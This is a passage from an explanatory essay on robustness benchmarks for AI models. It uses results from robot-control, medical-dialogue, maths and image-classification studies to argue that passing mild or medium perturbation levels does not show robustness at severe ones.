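| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera moved (5 to 50 degrees) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
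| Commands rotated (2 to 25 degrees) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Commands too strong or weak (5 to 50%) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Noise in the reported pose (2 to 50 mm) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average of the four | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The average declines smoothly, but none of the four curves follows it. The camera curve drops most between levels 2 and 3 and has almost levelled off by level 5, while the curve for rotated commands drops most at the end. The pose curve hardly changes. An engineer expecting success of about 0.81 at level 3 would be far too optimistic about a moved camera and too pessimistic about a noisy reading.

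The curves vary just as much between models. Rotating the commands reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.15 at level 5 but hardly affected X-VLA at any level. Averaging the models' results for rotation would therefore also mix steep and flat curves.

The decline appears in individual curves, so averaging doesn't create it. Of the 304 curves in *LIBERO-RIG* with ordered levels, 12 are completely flat, and in 287 of the other 292, success tends to fall as the level rises. Where and how far a curve drops depend on the model and the perturbation.

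These results come from one simulated arm, tested with one change at a time. The researchers chose a 5-degree camera shift as level 1, and they don't claim that their levels match the drift of real hardware.

### Robots that follow people

A test of robots that follow a person through a building shows the same mixture. In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested three models in simulation on 2,102 episodes. They pushed the robot steadily in one direction ("current"), turned it steadily to one side as it moved ("veer"), or pushed it back and forth unpredictably ("gust"). The four levels were 16%, 24%, 32% and 48% of a normal step or turn, so every model faced disturbances of the same physical size. The table gives the share of clean success that each model lost at the harshest level.

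| Model | Current | Veer | Gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 66% | 54% | 36% |
| LightNav-0 | 47% | 7% | 19% |
| OmTrackVLA | 59% | 80% | 33% |

Success fell at nearly every level, but at very different rates. In one of the three collections of buildings, LightNav-0 succeeded in 90.6% of clean episodes. Its success rate at successive levels was 89.3%, 89.3%, 87.6% and 84.8% under veer, and 85.4%, 81.6%, 69.8% and 40.1% under current. The ranking of the models also changed, with OmTrackVLA losing less than Uni-NaVid under current but much more under veer.

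Veer has no effect when the robot stands still or turns on the spot, so a model that often does either would be perturbed less. This can't explain LightNav-0's advantage over Uni-NaVid, because veer affected 80% of LightNav-0's steps and only 57% of Uni-NaVid's.

Current and gust had the same typical size per step, but gust harmed every model less than current did at the two harshest levels. Zlotnikov and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence, because gust's random pushes partly cancel out while current's steady push adds up. A severity scale that measures only the size of each push does not account for persistence.

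### Robot arms with worn or overloaded joints

In *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) simulated mechanical faults in a robot arm at five levels of severity. They tested π0.5 with and without a procedure that updates the model during use to offset the errors. Success generally fell as the faults got worse, again at very different rates. With the procedure, it fell from 84.3% at level 1 to 56.8% at level 5 under a heavy payload, from 92.4% to 84.8% with gear play that grew during the episode, and from 65.2% to 60.5% with friction that grew during the episode.

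Lee and colleagues describe the friction and gear-play scenarios as the least sensitive to severity. That is true between levels 1 and 5, but the same model succeeded in 95.8% of clean episodes, and it had already lost about 31 of the 35 points that friction took off this score by level 1. The friction scale runs from 1.5 times to twice the normal amount, so a graph that started at level 1 would leave out most of the drop and make friction look nearly harmless. Some of those 31 points may come from other faults, because the friction test keeps small amounts of gear play and flexing at every level, while the clean runs switch them off.

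## Tests in which failure is sudden, early or absent

Many curves don't decline gradually. Some stay nearly flat and then drop, some are close to zero by the mildest level, and others never fall. The shape alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because a tester can produce a sudden drop by switching to a different kind of perturbation, and a flat line by changing something the model never uses.

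### A late drop in medical diagnosis

In *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), five language models acted as doctors for 85 simulated patients. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, played every patient, using a list of 8 to 16 facts about each case. The doctor asked questions for up to 20 turns and then gave a diagnosis, and a judging model decided whether it matched the correct one. The doctors could not order laboratory tests or rely on a physical examination.

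With cooperative patients, the doctors were right 78.8% of the time on average. The researchers then made the patients difficult in one of five ways, at a moderate or an extreme level. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points.

| What changes | Moderate level | Effect | Extreme level | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the account | Occasional contradictions | −3.1 | Fabrication | −22.4 |
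| Beliefs about the illness | Partial understanding | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
| Openness | Reluctant to share | −2.8 | Withholds facts | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatient | −6.6 | Domineering | −8.2 |
| Clarity of speech | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |

False beliefs about the illness do moderate harm at the first level and roughly twice as much at the second. Inconsistent accounts do little harm at the level of occasional contradictions but a great deal at the level of fabrication. Over the 425 consultations at each level, occasional contradictions reduced the number of correct diagnoses by 13, and fabrication reduced it by 95. The loss from fabrication was statistically significant for all five models, and the loss from occasional contradictions for none.

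Individual models varied around the average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost nothing to occasional contradictions and 22.3 points to fabrication, while DeepSeek V3.2 declined fairly evenly, from 74.1% to 65.9% and then 54.1%. Each case is worth 1.2 points, so small differences between models mean little. For example, GPT-5.4 overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro under fabrication by only three cases.

The jump may occur because the patient's behaviour changes from contradicting himself to inventing symptoms. A contradiction gives the doctor two versions of a fact, at least one of which may be true, whereas invented symptoms can lead the doctor towards an illness the patient doesn't have. A language model wrote a separate script for each patient, and the fabrication scripts contain both behaviours. In a case of positional vertigo, which causes brief dizziness when the head moves, the patient denies vomiting and later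 admits it, and says the attack lasted 10 to 15 minutes and later says about 3. Further questions can resolve these contradictions, and all five models made the right diagnosis.

Invented symptoms did more damage in another case, although that patient was also in denial about the illness. The patient was having a severe reaction to an antipsychotic drug, with fever, rigidity and confusion, but also made up a pounding headache and a sore neck. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, asked what medicines the patient was taking, learned about the antipsychotic and correctly diagnosed the reaction.

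The amount of information that patients disclosed also suggests that fabrication matters. The share of true facts revealed was only 0.06 lower for patients who fabricated than for cooperative ones. It fell by 0.08 when patients withheld facts or were domineering, yet those behaviours reduced accuracy less than half as much. Luo and colleagues conclude that false information misleads the models' reasoning and that asking more questions can't correct this.

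That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't show that the models have a threshold for inconsistency. To find one, a tester would have to increase the number of contradictions without adding invented symptoms, and grade the invented symptoms separately. Some cases with invented symptoms may also be impossible to diagnose from conversation alone. The researchers kept a case only if at least one model could diagnose the cooperative version, which doesn't establish that anyone could diagnose the version with invented symptoms.

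Scores sometimes fall mostly at the severe level even when all three levels use the same kind of change. Chen and colleagues shook a robot's camera with rotations of up to 0.7, 2.8 and 8.4 degrees, and increased its sideways movement in the same proportions. GR00T-N1.7, a controller from Nvidia, completed 66% of its tasks at mild, 64% at medium and 31.5% at severe. π0.5 completed 72%, 63% and 23.5%.

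The second step is wider than the first, which explains part of the drop, but both controllers also lost more points per degree of rotation as the shaking grew. GR00T-N1.7 lost about 1 point per degree between mild and medium and about 6 between medium and severe. π0.5 lost about 4 and 7 over the same intervals.

### A late drop caused by different questions

Golsefid's pooled curves, which include the unanswerable questions, decline gently through level 4 and then fall steeply. Between the clean baseline and level 5, accuracy drops from 0.98 to 0.65 for o4-mini, from 0.94 to 0.46 for gemini-2.5-flash, from 0.89 to 0.41 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.72 to 0.41 for phi4-mini.

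According to Golsefid, the main cause is the impossible premises at level 5. The next table shows how well the four models recognised each kind of unanswerable question.

| Level | Why the question has no answer | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential information is missing | 0.92–0.95 |
| 2 | The evidence is fabricated | 0.78–0.90 |
| 3 | Nobody can know the value yet | 0.36–0.74 |
| 4 | The question concerns an invented entity | 0.33–0.67 |
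| 5 | The premise is impossible | 0.07–0.47 |

On problems with impossible premises, o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini scored only 0.07 to 0.08. They usually did the arithmetic and returned a number, even though the prompt told them not to invent an answer if the premise was false.

Impossible premises don't explain the drop for phi4-mini. It scored 0.47 on them, which is higher than its pooled score of 0.41 at level 5, so they raised the pooled score slightly. Conflicting instructions and typing errors are more likely causes, because phi4-mini fell below 80% of its clean baseline in both families. For the other three models, impossible premises are a good explanation for much of the drop, although conflicting instructions also contribute.

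Newer models are much better than older ones at rejecting impossible problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The prompt didn't warn the models that some problems were impossible, but they could answer "cannot solve". Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the older Sonnet 5 rejected three and Haiku 4.5 rejected two.

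These questions differ from Golsefid's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that the near-total failure of Golsefid's three models isn't a general limit of language models. A model that solves more problems also doesn't necessarily reject more impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 solvable problems but rejected only 7 of the impossible problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

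Whether a response counts as a failure can also depend on which part of it the tester scores. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 impossible problems between them. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and still marked the original as "solved". One problem described a beam whose end should have lifted by 3.49 mm, but gave a gauge reading that showed it moving down. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored it and gave the solution for a lifted beam.

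Software that read only the status would miss the flaw, which an engineer would learn about by reading the whole response. Yang and Wang then retested four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain any defect. Rejection increased significantly in three models, but three also solved fewer of the valid problems. The drop at a level made up of impossible questions therefore depends partly on the answer format.

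### Failure at the mildest level

Two of the robot controllers that Chen and colleagues tested failed almost completely when one irrelevant clause was added to the full original instruction. OpenVLA-OFT completed 0.5% of its tasks and AVA-VLA 1.5%, compared with 92.5% and 95% on clean tasks. They did no better with two or three extra clauses. The other five controllers kept about 60 to 73% of their success rate on clean tasks.

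The curves for OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA are flat because of a floor effect. The first extra clause reduced both success rates to almost zero, so more clauses could barely lower them. The models' failure thresholds are somewhere between no extra clause and one, and the test has no level in that range. A tester could look for the thresholds by adding a few words at a time.

Adding different clauses to the instruction could also show what causes the failure. Chen and colleagues suggest checking how the models process the instruction's format, what they attend to and what their training covered. If a neutral clause of the same length did as much harm, the problem would probably be length or format. If only a clause about another object did harm, the models would more likely be confusing two tasks. OpenVLA-OFT kept 64 to 67% of its clean success in the other three language families, so not every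 change in wording makes it fail.

Medical image classifiers can also fail at the first level, at least when an attacker chooses the perturbation. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained a DenseNet121 classifier to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They then attacked it with the fast gradient method, which uses the classifier's gradients to calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, then shifts every pixel that way by the same small amount.

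The researchers tested clean images and attacks at 14 evenly spaced strengths. The smallest attack changed each pixel by at most 2.1% of the full intensity range, too little for a person to notice.

| Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.3% |
| 2.1% | 62.0% |
| 4.3% | 64.0% |
| 6.4% | 60.0% |
| 15% | 43.3% |
| 30% | 34.7% |

Guessing would score 33.3%, so the strongest attack left almost no useful ability. Half of the total loss came in the first of the 14 steps. A curve with only these levels can't show whether accuracy fell gradually or collapsed at some point between the zero and 2.1% levels.

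Accuracy rises from 62.0% to 64.0% at the second step, a budget of 4.3%, although Gabriel and Yusuf describe the decline as monotonic. The difference is three of the 150 test images, which could easily be chance in an ordinary test. But worst-case accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so the attack isn't finding the worst case at 4.3%, where the true worst-case accuracy is at most 62.0%.

The result is good evidence that this classifier is vulnerable to an attacker who knows its internal workings, but much weaker evidence about how it handles ordinary X-rays. Gabriel and Yusuf argue that compression and differences between scanners cause changes of similar size, and that clinical systems may therefore already be at risk in routine use. But they didn't test random noise or compression of the same size, which may do far less harm than a targeted attack. They also trained the classifier on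 only 600 images, so a system trained on far more data might behave differently.

One of their attempted defences was to blur the attacked images slightly before classifying them, but accuracy fell to 34.7%. The blur may have removed details that the classifier needs, which would suggest a weakness to ordinary damage as well. Testing clean X-rays with the same blur would show how much harm the blur does by itself.

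### A flat curve after a large first loss

A curve can also drop sharply at the mildest level and then stay flat well above zero. TBD-VLA, another controller that Chen and colleagues tested, responded this way to motion blur. The table gives the retained success of five controllers.

| Controller | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
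| GR00T-N1.7 | 66.3% | 66.8% | 55.8% |
| TBD-VLA | 68.6% | 69.6% | 67.5% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

TBD-VLA did far better than OpenVLA-OFT under severe blur, but its flat curve doesn't show that it is robust to blur. It completed 95.5% of clean tasks and 65.5% of mildly blurred ones, so it had lost 30 points before the curve flattened. Someone who needed a robot to succeed 90% of the time could not use it at any of the three blur levels. With an 80% threshold, the collapse point for both models is mild blur.

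The slope between levels measures only the further harm from stronger blur. UniVLA's curve is nearly flat too, because the model had already lost almost all of its performance at the mild level. If we judged robustness by the slope alone, UniVLA would look much more robust than π0.5.

The cause of TBD-VLA's first loss is uncertain, and how we interpret the flat part depends heavily on it. The loss isn't specific to blur. At the mildest level, TBD-VLA completed between 62% and 72% of its tasks in 19 of the 22 perturbation families, including 62.5% with a slight change in lighting, 70% with a lightly reworded instruction and 69.5% with a small change in the weight and friction of objects. As with π0.5's early losses, the cause could be a general sensitivity or a difference in set-up between the clean and perturbed runs.

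A separate study makes a difference in set-up seem more likely. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on the same four groups of simulated tasks, using levels 3 to 5 of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The next table shows their π0.5 results, averaged over the four groups.

| Corruption | Clean | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 96.8% | 81.8% | 48.2% | 17.8% |
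| JPEG compression | 96.8% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The steep fall under motion blur agrees with Chen and colleagues' results, but the compression results don't. Fu and colleagues found a loss of about 2 points under heavy compression, whereas Chen and colleagues found a loss of 22.5 under very light compression. The two studies ran the controller with different software and settings, so the scores needn't match exactly, but it is hard to see how light compression alone could do so much more harm.

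A limit on the length of each attempt may be one cause. Chen and colleagues report a limit of 220 steps for every task. RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*, a guide to running these tasks, recommends at least 520 steps for the ten longest, because the limit should cover the longest training demonstration. If the shorter limit had applied only to the perturbed runs, many of those ten tasks would have failed in almost every family. They make up a quarter of the test, so the loss could have reached 25 points.

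But Chen and colleagues describe the time limit as the same for all runs. π0.5 also completed 93% of its tasks with five extra objects in the scene, which it could not have done if all the long tasks had run out of time. So the limit could explain the first loss only if it varied between runs, and nothing in the paper suggests that it did.

If the set-up caused the first loss, motion blur may barely affect TBD-VLA. If the loss is real, TBD-VLA fails on about 30% of tasks after almost any small change. Both explanations fit the three perturbed scores, so the flat part alone can't show that TBD-VLA is robust.

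Even if TBD-VLA does tolerate blur, that tolerance would not extend to other perturbations. When readings of the robot's own position were missing, TBD-VLA completed 68% of its tasks at the mild level, 39.5% at medium and 0.5% at severe.

### Severe perturbations that do little harm

Severe perturbations don't always make a model fail. The table shows the collapse points that Golsefid found for the six answer-preserving families, using 80% of the clean baseline as the threshold.

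| Perturbation family | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | None | None | None | None |
| Typing errors and other noise | None | None | None | Level 2 |
| Formatting | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Padding | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |

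The two strongest models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, did not collapse in any of the first five families, and heavy changes to the text had almost no effect on either. Stability, which gives more weight to heavily altered questions, ranged from 0.965 to 0.990 for o4-mini in those families, compared with accuracy of 0.980 on the unaltered questions. For gemini-2.5-flash, it ranged from 0.917 to 0.947, compared with accuracy of 0.943.

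In Golsefid's tests, a prediction of failure at level 5 would have been wrong for all ten combinations of these two models and five families. This is good evidence against assuming that a model which copes with medium perturbation must fail at severe. But the evidence covers one kind of task, based on 100 school maths problems. The automatic checks may also have removed the most damaged questions, and a harsher level might have produced a collapse.

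A weaker model can also withstand a perturbation that makes a stronger one collapse. gpt-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, while phi4-mini, which was 17 points less accurate on clean questions, did not collapse at any level. Differences in their prompts may have affected the comparison. phi4-mini was told to give a worked solution followed by the answer, while gpt-4o-mini was told to give only the final answer in a fixed format, though it wrote out its working anyway.

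A perturbation may do no harm because it accidentally makes part of the task easier. In the medical test, incoherent patients caused no significant loss of accuracy for any model, and average accuracy rose slightly. Luo and colleagues found that these patients gave long, rambling answers that revealed slightly more of the relevant facts. The result shows that the models can extract information from confused speech, but not how they would handle a patient who is both confused and nearly silent. The researchers recommend testing that combination.

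A model may also seem robust because it doesn't use the input that the tester is changing. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that rewriting the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success only from 97.1% to 81.5%, a much smaller loss than when they moved the camera. When they removed the instructions completely, the model succeeded about as often as before on tasks that involve picking up a particular object.

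The researchers next changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the controllers tended to carry out the original task. OpenVLA-OFT had apparently learned which movements went with which scene, so it could ignore the wording. In these tasks, its tolerance of rewording was not evidence that it understood the new words.

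The maths results are harder to explain this way, because a model needs the numbers in the question to work out the answer. A model could ignore the text only if it recognised the problem and had memorised the solution.

Fei and colleagues' results also make it harder to explain why OpenVLA-OFT failed after a single irrelevant clause was added to its instruction. If a controller ignores its instruction, an extra clause shouldn't change which task it attempts. The two studies may have tested versions that rely on language to different degrees, since Chen and colleagues used one trained on all four groups of tasks, and Fei and colleagues list such a version separately. Running the blank-instruction test on the version that failed would show whether it uses the instruction. If it succeeded with a blank instruction but failed with an extra clause, the likely cause would be how the software formats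 or processes longer instructions.

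## Why a pass at mild or medium severity does not show robustness

A pass at medium severity shows that a model can cope with perturbations of that severity, but not that it is robust in general.

1. To pass a level, a model has to reach a stated pass mark there, such as 80% correct. If every input has a single failure threshold, the score is the share of inputs whose thresholds lie above that level.
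2. The score doesn't depend on how far above the level those thresholds lie. An input that the model would fail after the slightest further increase counts as much as one that it would never fail.
3. The same score is therefore compatible with any result at a harsher level, from no further loss to failure on every input.
4. So the pass supports a claim up to the tested level and leaves everything harsher open.

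A model that passes at mild or medium severity may either pass or fail at severe levels. At level 2 of *LIBERO-RIG*, OpenVLA-OFT passed an 80% mark whether its main camera was moved or noise was added to its reported pose. At level 5, it failed most of the time with the camera moved but still passed easily with the noise.

Even a claim of robustness "up to the tested level" requires testing the milder levels too, because harm doesn't always grow with severity. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested models that take both pictures and text. Averaged over nine models, frosted-glass blur did the most harm at its low level and the least at its high level on both sets of questions, so a pass at high blur alone would be poor evidence about low blur.

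A model can be called *partly robust* if it meets a stated pass mark up to some severity and, beyond that, either fails or hasn't been tested. An engineer needs to know whether it failed or wasn't tested. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use "partial robustness" differently, for a curve that beats another over only part of the range.

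Even passing every level shows that a model is robust only up to the highest severity tested. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the usual five levels sometimes do not reach the limits of modern detection models.

### Rankings can reverse at the next level

A score at one severity doesn't show which of two models is more robust. Risse and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that both separate a set of points perfectly, one with a smooth boundary between the classes and the other with a wavy one. An attacker who can move each point by a distance $\varepsilon$ defeats the smooth classifier on half the points and the wavy one on none. With a distance of $2\varepsilon$, the attacker still defeats the smooth classifier on half the points but defeats the wavy one on all of them.

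Half of the smooth classifier's thresholds are at or below $\varepsilon$ and the rest are above $2\varepsilon$, while all of the wavy classifier's thresholds are between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. The wavy classifier therefore looks perfect when tested only at $\varepsilon$ and useless when tested only at $2\varepsilon$.

Risse and colleagues also prove a general version. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier has the lower error at every size in one set and the higher error at every size in the other.

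To illustrate the proof, suppose three points of one class lie on a line at −4.5, −6.5 and −6.5, and four points of the other class lie at 5.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 7.5. One classifier divides the classes at −4 and another at +4, so both classify all seven points correctly. The next table shows how many points an attacker can push across each dividing line.

| Largest move | Errors, line at −4 | Errors, line at +4 |
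|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

The better classifier changes at every step. Someone who tested moves of 1 and 3 would choose the line at +4, while someone who tested moves of 2 and 4 would choose the line at −4. Testing more sizes doesn't remove the problem, because more points can produce more reversals.

The theorem shows that reversals are possible, but its data were constructed to produce them, so it doesn't show how often real models change places. To find out, Risse and colleagues compared five published classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The attack could change each colour value by up to 1, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. The table gives the share of pictures each classifier got wrong.

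| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss (KW) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin regularisation for several distance measures | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures, has the lowest error at a perturbation size of 1/255. At 8/255 it has the highest error of the four methods designed for robustness, though only narrowly, at 0.92 against 0.91. Its reversal against robust loss is clearer, from an error 5 points lower at the smallest size to one 19 points higher at the largest.

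A test at 8/255 is also not absurdly severe. It changes each colour value by at most 8 steps, whereas in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the two most similar pictures from different classes differed by about 69 steps, or 0.27 of the full range, in at least one colour value.

The networks had only two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and all the methods date from 2020 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how current classifiers would rank. It does show that reversals can happen between real models at perturbation sizes that researchers were using. Many papers of the time couldn't have detected a reversal, since 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at only one perturbation size.

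### Training to one level

Reversals are more likely if developers train a model to pass at one perturbation size. Suppose a classifier's thresholds for 100 pictures are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, and its training penalises any threshold below 0.1. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to raise the 50 lowest thresholds to just above 0.1, say 0.11, and leave the others alone. Error at 0.1 then falls from 50% to zero, but error at 0.12 stays at 60%.

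Risse and colleagues found a possible case of this in networks trained against attacks of a fixed size. For two of four image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, the error curve changes slope at about the attack size used in training. They say this could be a sign of overfitting, and they report no such change for the other two collections.

Ordinary damage can produce a similar pattern. The copy of VGG-16 trained with a single blur radius handled that radius well but did much worse at a larger one. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best at medium severity may get the same result without training on the perturbation.

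### Text classifiers that separate only at higher levels

Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*. Their classifiers read the record of a medical article and label its type, such as a case report or a randomised trial. The type depends on how the researchers did the study and usually not on the disease or drug they studied, so a classifier that relies on disease names may mislabel articles when the topic changes.

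The perturbations replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of the biomedical terms in each record. One version replaced terms with synonyms, so "colorectal cancer" became "large intestine cancer". A harsher version replaced them with different concepts of the same type, such as a bladder cancer. The harshest replaced every term with a different concept and then deleted, inserted or swapped words at random.

Ming and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with three others. For the first of the three, they replaced the biomedical terms in half of the training records with markers such as "disorder" and "chemical". For the second, they used a different kind of adversarial training, which penalises the network for encoding an article's topic. The third combined both methods.

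With 30% of terms replaced by synonyms, the four classifiers' curves partly overlapped. At 50% and above, the two classifiers trained with masked terms consistently lost less performance than the other two. The table gives the results at the two ends of the scale. The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

| Training | F1, clean | F1, harshest level | Correct labels lost |
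|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Masked terms | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Topic penalty | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Someone who stopped testing at 30% synonyms would have had little reason to prefer masking. Its advantage at higher levels is modest, about 0.03, but far too large to be chance with 33,205 test articles.

The harshest level changes the kind of perturbation as well as the amount, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the amount. Random deletion may also remove a word like "randomised" that the correct label depends on. Topic is also sometimes legitimate evidence. The classifier trained with both methods missed a veterinary trial that the ordinary classifier had labelled correctly, apparently because it had learned to discount mentions of animals.

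### If severe conditions never occur

An engineer can reasonably dismiss a failure at a 50-degree camera shift if there is evidence that the robot's firmly bolted camera will never move that far. In *LIBERO-RIG*, π0.5 met the 80% mark with its main camera moved by up to 10 degrees. If a factory's records show that its cameras never move more than 10 degrees, the failures at 35 and 50 degrees are irrelevant to that factory.

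Chen and colleagues make a related point about perturbation families. A robot with frequent communication delays needs different strengths from one that works in poor light.

A medium pass can therefore be enough for a particular job, but showing this also requires evidence from the site of how often each severity occurs in use. A robustness test doesn't supply that evidence, and neither of these two robot benchmarks does.

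Saying that a condition never occurs is also a stronger claim than saying that it rarely occurs. A condition that affects one task in 1,000 will turn up about every two days for a robot that performs 500 tasks a day. If the owner moves the robot to another building, evidence about the first site may no longer apply.

### Extrapolating from a smooth curve

If performance declines smoothly, perhaps we can predict the severe score from the milder ones. Levene and Harris provide some support for this idea. They added random noise to the inputs of small neural networks on five data sets, in 100 small steps, and plotted how the error grew relative to the clean error. They found that one S-shaped formula, the Gompertz function, fitted every curve closely:

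$$f(x) = d + (a-d)\,e^{-e^{-b(x-c)}}.$$

Here $x$ is the strength of the noise, $d$ and $a$ are the lowest and highest values of the curve, $b$ sets its steepness, and $c$ is the point where the curve rises fastest. The error is nearly flat at first, then climbs quickly and levels off.

However, Levene and Harris fitted the formula to the whole range, so they didn't test whether the early part predicts the rest. The formula has four unknowns, and a tester with clean, mild and medium scores has only three points, too few to determine them. Assuming a simpler shape can give badly wrong predictions. For handwritten digits with noise on every pixel, the fitted curve reaches twice the clean error at a noise level of 0.15. A straight line from the clean error through that point predicts about 4 times the clean error at a level of 0.5, while the fitted curve gives 17 times.

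A formula can also fit well overall but poorly at one end. For the same digits, the formula explains 99.9% of the variation, but at zero noise it gives an error 0.63 times the clean error, when that ratio must be 1.

Even predicting how a model behaves between tested severities is unreliable, though it should be easier than predicting beyond them. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) uses results on clean images and at severities 1, 3 and 5 to predict a detector's behaviour at severities 2 and 4. Each learned method usually did better than assuming average behaviour, but did worse in 9 to 12 of the 34 conditions, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which predictions to distrust. For reduced contrast at severity 4, one method's error was 0.129, compared with 0.026 for the simple average.

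Some models' performance also drops sharply at higher severity levels, with little sign of this at milder ones. In *COD10K-C* (2026), a test of models that find camouflaged objects, two models declined sharply between levels 3 and 4 of blur. In Luo and colleagues' medical interviews, performance dropped sharply only when patients began to fabricate.

A weak test may still help predict the results of a stronger one if the tester records more than passes and failures. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 vision encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into numbers for other systems to use. They kept the permitted size of the change fixed and increased the attacker's search from 10 steps to 200. The number of steps is a different scale from perturbation strength, but the same question about prediction applies.

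The share of images that survived the weak attack did not predict how much more an encoder lost under the strong attack (rank correlation −0.006). The survival rate of ViT-B/16 fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, while that of DINO ViT-S/16 fell by only 2 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues then used a measurement that they call drift. It starts from the margin, which is the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

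$$\text{drift} = \frac{D_{10} - D_{1}}{L}.$$

$D_{10}$ is the fall in the margin after the ten-step attack, $D_1$ is the fall after a single step, and $L$ is the fall that a straight-line approximation predicts. High drift means that the ten-step attack reduced the margin much more than the single step did, so it's plausible that further steps would reduce it even more. An encoder's typical drift under the weak attack had a rank correlation of +0.811 with its later loss.

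This could save a lot of computing, since the attack took 2.15 GPU-hours for all the encoders at the weak setting and 41.03 at the strong one. Seventeen of the encoders lost at least 20 points under the strong attack. If a laboratory could run that attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17. Choosing by survival would find 5, about as many as choosing at random.

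Extrapolating from mild and medium scores can be a sensible way to decide which models to test first at the severe level. To use it instead of a severe test, a tester would need evidence that the same method had correctly predicted severe scores for similar models and the same perturbation family. Even then, the result would be a forecast and should be labeled as one.

### When rankings hold across levels

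A buyer who only wants the best of several models may not need an exact score at the severe level if the models keep the same ranking as severity increases, which they sometimes do. The four language models that Golsefid tested kept their order through level 4. Lee and colleagues found that their procedure for offsetting mechanical faults matched or beat the unmodified controller at nearly every level.

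Other rankings are less stable. In *LIBERO-RIG*, π0.5 had the highest average success on all four groups of tasks at level 3. At level 4, another controller, Cosmos Policy, overtook it on two of the four groups. At level 5, π0.5 and a third controller, OFT-Plus, were about equally likely to rank first in one group.

Even a small perturbation can change how language models rank. *Brittlebench* reports that a single change to the prompt altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though even a swap between two nearly equal models counts. The effect also depends heavily on the kind of change. Without worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 after adding quotation marks or line breaks around the question, but 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation.

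A stable ranking helps a buyer choose between models, but even the top-ranked model can fail often. At level 5 of *LIBERO-RIG*, no controller tested on all four groups reached the 80% mark with a turned or moved main camera, a displaced base or a changed table height.

### Frequent mild failures against rare severe ones

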